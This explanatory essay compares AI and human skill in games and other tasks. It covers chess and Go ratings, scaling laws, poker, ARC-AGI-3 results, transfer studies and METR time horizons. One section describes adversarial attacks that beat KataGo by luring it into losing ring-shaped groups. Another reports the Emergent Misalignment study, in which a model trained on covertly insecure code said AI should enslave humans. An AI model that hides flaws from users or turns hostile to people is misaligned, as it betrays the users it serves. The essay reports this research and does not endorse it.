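Chess programs have improved since then, and Stockfish now uses a neural network too. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2840 that month, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). The gap is 952 points, so Carlsen's expected score is

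1 / (1 + 10^(952/400)) ≈ 0.004.

That is about one point in 241 games, or two draws and 239 losses.

This calculation treats the two ratings as if they were on the same scale, but Carlsen's comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against programs. Elo ratings only predict results between players in the same pool. If CCRL added 300 points to every program's rating, its list would predict games between programs just as well, but the gap with Carlsen would grow by 300. CCRL's ratings are also for faster games, in which each program has about two minutes plus a second per move, whereas Carlsen's rating is for games that can last for hours.

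Other rating lists lead to quite different estimates. Understanding AI used a rating of 3545 for Stockfish in late 2023, which would give Carlsen one point in about 59 games. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) puts Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 in Fischer Random, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. If we compared that with Carlsen's ordinary rating, which isn't a valid comparison, we would expect him to score one point in about 1,270 games. The exact figure therefore means little, but on any of these estimates Carlsen would lose nearly every game.

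### How close are programs to perfect play?

Perfect play is the upper limit for any program, and in some games researchers know the result of perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and in 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced the same result for Othello. No future program, however intelligent, can beat an opponent that follows the solution to either game. Checkers also left little room to improve on the very best people. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player for decades, lost only a handful of serious games in about 40 years.

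Chess is far too complicated to solve in this way, but most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, programs should draw with each other more often as they get closer to perfect play. About 46% of the games on CCRL's list, which includes fairly weak programs, are draws. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 62% of its 27,000 games against strong programs. Against Reckless, its closest rival in the test, it drew 69% of 3,000 games, won 670 and lost 256.

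Those losses suggest that Stockfish still makes mistakes. But testers often start games from lopsided openings to get fewer draws, and a program can lose from a bad enough opening without making a mistake.

Draws also limit how high a rating can go. A perfect player that drew 90% of its games against Stockfish and won the other 10% would score 55%, which would put its rating only about 35 points above Stockfish's. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026) already shows the top three programs in Fischer Random within 20 points of each other. They may be approaching the limit, or their developers may be using similar methods.

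Go players can measure distance from perfect play in *handicap stones*, the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start. An old saying was that a top professional would need about three of them against God. In *Strength as error distribution*, a discussion on a Go forum, one contributor makes a "very rough guess" that strong professionals lose about 50 points per game through mistakes, which would put them three to five stones below perfect play. Another guess in the discussion is that the best programs lose only about 10 points.

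A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how far ahead of people programs are. Shin Jin-seo, the world's best Go player, faced KataGo, a very strong program that anyone can download. Shin started with two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game. The Chinese newspaper report 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

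Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5 (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). In the second game, Shin chose an opening that quickly settled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

If Shin's 2–1 win means that a 17-point start made the match about even, KataGo was roughly 17 points better than Shin under these conditions. That is only about a third of the 50 points that supposedly separate strong professionals from perfect play. But Shin is better than most professionals, and KataGo would have been stronger with more time. These estimates are too rough to show whether the best programs play Go almost perfectly or are still far from perfect.

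### What does more computing power buy?

Even in games that can be played far better than the best people play them, each further improvement may take more computation than the last. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this because researchers can make it harder by using a bigger board, and a program already existed that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

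Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes using AlphaZero's method and had them play each other. Between random and perfect play, using ten times as much computing power in training raised a program's rating by about 500 points. Each doubling added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two-thirds of games against a program trained with half as much. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, two games about making rows.

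Jones mentions a simple contest that gives the same result. Each player draws random numbers, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as their opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. Perhaps a program with more computing power likewise considers more strategies and is more likely to find the best one, though Jones says the matching result could be a coincidence.

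The returns diminish in one sense, because the first 150 points might take one extra day of computing, the next 150 two days and the next 150 four. They diminish faster if we measure success against people. A program that leads a human champion by 400 points already scores 91%. Another doubling of computing would raise that to 96%, and the one after that to 98%. Each doubling would add as many points to the program's rating as before, but the program would have few games left to win.

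Jones's programs stopped improving once they played perfectly. Reaching perfect play on a 9×9 board took less than three hours on one graphics card, but the computing power needed rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that continued up to a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years. A program can therefore improve smoothly and predictably without ever getting near perfect play.

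Programs can also use computing power during a game to search through possible moves. In Jones's experiments, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

### Luck and hidden cards

A poker player can make the best possible decision and still lose because of the cards. In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four top professionals. It won an average of about 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets).

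This is a large advantage in poker, but it would be hard to notice in one evening. If the result of a single hand typically varies by 15 big blinds, Libratus would be ahead about 54% of the time after 100 hands, about 84% of the time after 10,000, and almost certainly after 120,000. If a task is like poker and people get only a few attempts at it, a superhuman system may not do noticeably better than a good human.

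Hidden cards create another limit, because players have to be unpredictable. The perfect strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each option at random a third of the time. In the long run, this strategy breaks even against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. A player who noticed that habit could win every round with paper, but would then be predictable too.

Poker programs look for a similar strategy that no opponent can beat. They play against themselves many times and gradually shift towards the choices that would have won more money. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, this strategy makes money from people, but only because they often make bets that lose to it. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues built a program for a simpler form of two-player poker. It played so close to perfectly that a more intelligent program could win almost nothing from it, and a person could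 play against it for a lifetime without being sure it was beatable.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

These comparisons measure average strength, which can hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any person. Yet human amateurs can beat the new program, because it is bad at ordinary Go.

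The adversary lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. More search helps, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

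People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Elo ratings cannot describe this situation. A 97% score against KataGo implies that the adversary is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, which is itself far stronger than any professional. By that reasoning, an amateur should have no chance against the adversary. The ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Here, the adversary usually beats KataGo and KataGo usually beats amateurs, but amateurs usually beat the adversary.

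*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to KataGo's training data. This stopped the original adversary completely, but a retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in an earlier version and won 91% of games when that version searched less, though still enough to play at a superhuman level.

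The researchers then put a program through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and the program learned to stop them. The last adversary still won 42% of games when the program searched heavily. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked, won 81% of games at a lower level of search but only 4% when the program searched more. Finally, the researchers tried a different kind of neural network from the one KataGo uses, and an adversary won 78% of games against it.

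The repairs made attacks harder, but people would not have needed them, because the variations that fooled the repaired programs look almost the same to a human player and are no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may rarely meet an opponent that attacks rings, so it may learn little about defending them. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

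So KataGo is far better than people on average but worse in the worst case researchers have found. People may have similar weaknesses, but nobody can make a frozen copy of a top player and train a program against it for millions of games to find them. A person who lost a ring of stones would probably watch out for rings in the next game, though, while KataGo will keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it.

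### People got better too

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that most professionals would have rejected. This "Move 37" turned out to be excellent, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits it with showing Go players strategies they had not explored.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

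Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that programs recommend. Even so, professionals had seemed to be at their limit, but they could still improve with a better method, like the two-finger typist. According to Lantz's *go lives*, KataGo was especially useful for learning because it estimates how many points ahead a player is, which is how people judge a game. Earlier programs gave only the chance of winning.

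In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess ideas taken from AlphaZero. They looked inside its network for ideas that human players did not seem to use, then found positions where those ideas led to the best move. Four top grandmasters studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and all four got better at solving positions of this kind. The group was very small, and some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. But these players had already spent most of their lives studying chess, so even a small improvement suggests they had not reached the limit of what a person can learn. Much of AlphaZero's advantage is probably harder to teach, because it examines 80,000 positions a second and people cannot.

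## Do skills carry over between tasks in AI systems?

Skills often carry over between tasks in AI systems that learn from many kinds of material, but heavy training on one task can leave a system's other abilities unchanged or make them worse. Champion game programs are extremely narrow. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, shogi and Go, but each AlphaZero network could play only one of them.

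AlphaZero's training method works for several games, but each trained system plays only one. Similarly, a university can train dentists and pilots even if no graduate can do both jobs.

Even AlphaZero's method needs some human help with each new game. *Learning to Play* explains that people had to design by hand how the network took in the board and how it put out moves. In *general game playing* contests, programs have to work this out for themselves from a description of the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each game into computer code, which a search program then used to look ahead. They tested this system on ten games, four of them invented for the experiment, and it matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly on nine. The system could take up a new game without further training.

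### Agents trained on many games

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was an early attempt to train a single network to do many kinds of tasks. It learned 604, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating specialist programs, and on more than 450 of the tasks it scored at least half as well as the specialist. Its earlier training helped it learn some new tasks faster, but did not help with Boxing, an Atari game it had not trained on.

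DeepMind tested transfer between games in 2024 with SIMA, an agent that follows everyday-language instructions such as "chop down the tree" in 3D video games. An agent trained on nine games did better than agents each trained on one. DeepMind also trained agents on all but one of the games. These agents did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as agents trained only on that game.

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict this. Most 3D games involve walking around, turning the camera, picking things up and opening menus, so an agent that has learned to do these in eight games can already do much of what the ninth requires. Atari games have less in common. Jumping in one and punching in another look different on screen and need different timing.

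A year later, DeepMind combined the agent with its Gemini language model to make SIMA 2. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, this helped the agent understand and act in games it had not trained on. A language model may have learned that an axe cuts wood before it ever uses one in a particular game.

### Can AI learn an unfamiliar game?

In a 2026 paper, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that AI is still poor at games it has not seen before. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons:

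- Programs that learn by trial and error become experts in the exact game they practised, and may fail if someone changes the colours or moves things around on the screen.
- Programs that plan ahead need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games cannot provide.
- Language models learn from text, which contains few records of what a player saw and did from moment to moment.

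Togelius and colleagues think that language models are good at programming because it resembles a game with clear rules and quick feedback that the models have been trained on extensively. When a model is given an unfamiliar game, they wrote, "the result is almost certain failure." In the NYU Tandon interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius pointed out that, oddly, a model can write a playable game from one prompt and then be unable to play it.

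*AI GameStore* (February 2026) supports this view. It tested seven leading models on 100 new games modelled on popular ones from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. On most of the games, the best model scored less than 10% of the human average in short sessions.

Since then, models have improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to press buttons, notice what changes, work out the goal and use what they learn on harder levels. The games are turn-based, and their designers left out symbols that depend on cultural knowledge, such as a red heart meaning an extra life.

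Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a button did without realising why it mattered. Sometimes they passed a level by luck and took a false theory into the next one. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrongly thought that clicking teleported its character. It still finished the first level in 37 actions, but then got stuck on the second.

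Within months, the best score rose to 100%. Results depend heavily on what information the model retains between moves, so there are two sets of scores. In the standard test, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, using features its developer built for this purpose.

| Model | Date | Standard test | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
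| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI complained that the standard test discarded its model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes both kinds of score. The higher scores are more relevant to whether AI can learn a new game at all, because a real user would leave the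 memory features on.

The models also learn quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with its memory features on needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

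Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules and used them to plan. For example, it noted "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a puzzle with sliding parts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, writing equations for reflections. Algebra is useful in many subjects, so this looks like a general skill carrying over to a new task.

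Smaller models can also learn about new games without training on them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a freely available model that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard while running offline on one graphics card. The model tested ideas about each game and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful code to files. Its network did not train on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in these notes and its working memory.

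Togelius's claim of almost certain failure is therefore out of date for small puzzle games. Some of the improvement may be near transfer, since developers can train models on similar games. But Astra still had to discover the rules of each new game.

Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test, in which a system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store without having trained on them, in about the time a person needs. Many of these games are fast, last for dozens of hours and have no single goal. ARC Prize agrees that its own games are far simpler than the real world, because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a definite end. In September, Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That is impressive, but Portal came out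 in 2007, the internet is full of guides to it, and most people finish it in a few hours.

### Why language models are broad to begin with

A chess master spends ten years on chess, but a language model may train on a chess book, a contract and a recipe within a fraction of a second. The model therefore learns a broad range of skills even if nothing it learns about contracts helps with recipes.

Researchers can test whether skills also transfer by changing one part of a model's training. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared models trained only on ordinary text with models also trained on computer programs. Adding programs helped most with programming tasks, where performance improved about twelvefold, but it also improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%.

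This is still more encouraging than most brain-training results. But a large collection of programs is much more varied than a memory game, since it includes tax calculations, physics simulations and comments in plain English. Long and varied schooling may therefore be a better comparison than brain training.

### Does mathematical training improve anything else?

After this broad training, developers train models further on particular kinds of task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues took more than 20 freely available models with extra training in reasoning and tested them on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains on the other tasks.

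These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took one model, Qwen3-14B, and trained copies of it only on mathematics, using two methods:

- In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model.
- In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

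The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields. The copy that imitated solutions got better at mathematics but often lost some of its other abilities.

One explanation is that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does well, while imitation trains it to copy someone else's answers, which may also change how it handles unrelated tasks. Huan and colleagues found that imitation altered the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that models forgot more when training moved their answers further from their original ones.

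Reinforcement learning may also bring out skills that a model already has. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used it to train models on six kinds of task. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, even when the reinforcement learning was in another field. They improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables, which are less common in that text, mainly when they practised those tasks directly.

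This supports part of David Hugh-Jones's argument that AI will have to master fields one by one. If a job involves skills that people rarely write about, training a model in mathematics may not help it much with that job. But many fields have large literatures, and the controlled experiments contradict the simpler claim that reinforcement learning on one task improves nothing else.

### Can a model get better at mathematics by playing games?

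Two studies from 2025 are close to a machine version of chess lessons for children. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, play simple games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player gets one card and the higher card wins, unless one player bets and the other folds.

The model practised only this game, yet its average score rose by 8.6 percentage points on mathematics tests and 8.4 on tests of general reasoning. Another copy trained to imitate 25,000 games by an expert player improved less. Training on several games worked better than training on one.

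Liu and colleagues read the model's reasoning to see what had carried over. In poker, it had learned to consider each case separately and weigh it by its probability. For example, a player holding the queen knows that the opponent has either the jack or the king, and can work out whether a bet pays on average. The model used similar steps in mathematics problems.

*Play to Generalize*, by Yunfei Xie and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process pictures, on a task about rotating objects and on Snake, a game in which a growing snake has to avoid walls and its own tail. The model's average score on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose by about 3 percentage points, and it kept its general ability to understand images. It did slightly better on these tests than a similar model trained on mathematics problems of this kind.

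These results count as far transfer because Snake has no equations in it. Researchers can also copy a model and train only one of the copies, which avoids a problem in studies of children, where cleverer children may be more likely to choose to play games.

But a model's score can rise without the game having taught it anything useful, much as children can do better because of extra attention. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random while it practised mathematics. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, but they seem to have encouraged the model's existing habit of writing out code to help it think. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards.

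Both game studies began with Qwen models, so they might have benefited from something similar. A later version of *SPIRAL* also found gains in Llama models, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. A stronger test would include a copy of the model that plays the same games with random rewards, as a kind of active control. It would also help to know how long the gains last and whether they remain in models already trained heavily in mathematics. When Liu and colleagues tried their method on a stronger reasoning model, the average gain was only 2 percentage points.

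We can't directly compare these gains with the effects of chess lessons on children, because the studies used different scales. The models also started out having read a huge amount of mathematics, and poker may have taught them to use it more carefully. A term of chess can't do the same for a child who has never learned fractions.

### When learning one thing harms another

*Negative transfer* happens when learning one task worsens performance on another. In neural networks, an extreme form is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and many tasks share the same ones. If it learns one game and then trains only on a second, the training may overwrite weights it used to play the first game.

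In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), James Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games in turn. They reduced forgetting by estimating which weights mattered most for earlier games and making those weights harder to change. The network learned to play several of the games, but scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

People usually forget less drastically than AI systems do, but developers can avoid much of this forgetting by mixing old and new tasks during training or by keeping separate copies of a model. Forgetting is therefore a bigger obstacle for a system that learns continuously on the job than for one trained on everything at once.

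Old knowledge can also interfere with new tasks. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed at ARC-AGI-3, they often mistook its games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Pong or Breakout. ARC Prize found that a model could build a whole theory of a game from a slight visual resemblance, then waste moves testing it. The chess experts made a similar mistake when they missed a better move because a familiar one came to mind first. The later models' near-perfect scores suggest that this interference is not a permanent feature of language models.

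Sometimes a kind of behaviour, rather than a skill, carries over between tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, the trained model said that AI should enslave humans.

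The bad code was not enough to cause this. The model behaved normally after training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. From the first set of examples, the model seems to have learned something general, roughly that it was the sort of assistant that harms people.

People's skills often don't carry over, even between similar tasks. The runner who learned to remember 79 digits could still remember only about six letters. In Betley's experiment, by contrast, training a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow task changed how it answered questions about almost anything. This result is a reason to doubt that findings about human training apply to AI, but it doesn't show that useful skills will spread as easily as bad behaviour did.

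### How much experience do people and machines need?

People often need much less experience than machines to learn something. By the age of 13, a child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is more than 100,000 times as much language.

Video games show a similar gap. Popular Science mentions a program that needed 4 million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually learn a new game in under 10 hours.

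But people already know useful things when they start a new game, such as that ladders are for climbing, spikes hurt and keys open doors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. People then took more than 20 minutes to finish it instead of about 2. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) likewise notes that games people find intuitive probably suit the way people already think. People's quick learning in these comparisons is therefore partly transfer from the rest of their lives.

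Machines can also learn from less data. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned Atari games from the equivalent of two hours of play each, and did better than a human tester on more than half of them. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 visual puzzles and no text. It solved 44% of the test puzzles after an hour and a half of training on a home graphics card. The best language models now solve over 98% of puzzles of this type, but only after training on a large part of the internet.

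It therefore helps to count a learner's prior experience separately from the experience it needs on a new task. Language models need far more prior experience than people do, but ARC Prize found that Astra needed less experience than people on the new games in ARC-AGI-3. However, one Astra run through the private set of test games cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried.

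Needing a lot of experience mostly affects how quickly a system can learn a field and how much that costs. If a program needs 37 hours of practice, 100 copies that practise at once and share what they learn could finish in about 22 minutes. A program that learns little from each game can still become excellent at many games.

Needing many examples to learn a skill can limit an AI system's breadth when experience is scarce and nobody can produce more. Few people have ever led a country through a financial crisis, and a thousand copies of a model can't each try it to see what works. A system that needs thousands of examples could never become good at this by practice alone, so it would have to rely on transfer from history, economics and smaller decisions, as human leaders do. Success at unfamiliar games is most relevant here because it shows that a model can sometimes work out new rules from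 a few observations. But a model playing ARC-AGI-3 soon finds out whether it was right, and it can usually try again.

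## How even are the abilities of today's strongest models?

The strongest AI models are good at more things than any one person, but their abilities are uneven. They can finish some programming tasks that take people about a week, yet in November 2026 they still did worse than people at some work that depends on judgement. Comparing finished models across many tests shows how broad their abilities have become, whatever the cause.

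### A common factor in test scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people do on mental tests.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. A second factor mainly reflected extra strength in mathematics and programming. Together with a third, these factors accounted for about 97% of the variation.

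In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. In newer models, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a second factor that he called "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models scored so highly on it. These models were good at working as agents but weaker at mathematics and at understanding images.

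Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain that single benchmarks are a poor guide to long-term progress. A weak model and an extremely weak one both score 0% on a hard test, and two strong models can both score close to 100% on an easy one. Their solution resembles Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents:

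expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model 2 units below it should score 12%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

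The index is weak evidence for a common factor, because its formula assumes one. The formula would give each model a single number even if programming and law were unrelated abilities. The index's units are also hard to interpret. The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale guarantees that each extra point represents the same improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature.

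### Why do the scores rise together?

Scores in different subjects could rise together even if no ability helps another. A new model is usually trained with more computing power, more text and better methods than the last one, so it improves at law, history and programming at the same time. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet would have larger vocabularies, but only because they were older.

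The early studies support this explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the main factor rose steadily with the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Companies also train their models on much of the same text, and many freely available models are modified copies of one another, so 591 models provide less evidence than 591 unrelated learners would.

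This also makes it misleading to compare the 80% figure with the 40–60% of variation that *g* typically accounts for in people. *g* describes differences between people with similar brains and amounts of experience, whereas the AI studies mixed small, weak models with large, strong ones. A fairer comparison would include only models that date from the same few months and used similar amounts of computing power.

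A single common factor could explain all the differences between models' scores, and each model's abilities could still be uneven. Suppose the average person scores 50 on both a mathematics test and a research-planning test. Three models score 60, 70 and 80 on the first and 10, 15 and 20 on the second. Scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, but every model is better than the average person at mathematics and far worse at planning research.

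The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but that this doesn't hold for AI. One of her examples is a problem about someone who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse.

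Apple's models are now more than a year old, and the best current models are much stronger at mathematics. Mitchell's point is consistent with the common factor, because a benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions and can hide odd failures on particular ones.

### METR's tests of long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then see how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its standard analysis amounts to

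chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*k*),

where *L* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's *time horizon* and *k* is how quickly success falls with length. A model has a 50% chance on a task as long as its horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was about five times shorter. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then complete about 80% of 8-hour tasks.

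That paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means they slightly more than tripled each year. METR's updated analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year.

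The models did worse at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, although news accounts differ on this result. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

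Designing a test for AI is a fair example of research work, because it requires thinking of an ability worth measuring, finding tasks that depend on it and anticipating how a model might cheat. Results on the philosophy task are harder to interpret because they depend on whose scores count as correct.

Models improve most easily at *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It is harder to check whether a new research direction is good, and the answer may take years to appear. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tasks and said it was no surprise that models fall short on them.

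METR has long warned that a model's time horizon doesn't mean it can do any job of that length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that models score lower when people judge the whole result. For example, a program might pass every automatic test but be too messy for a colleague to use.

Long horizons are also hard to measure because METR has to know how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) increased its set to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and had to estimate the times for the rest.

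ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could be 17 or 92. Including people's failed attempts would make horizons 28–47% longer.

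A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

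### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

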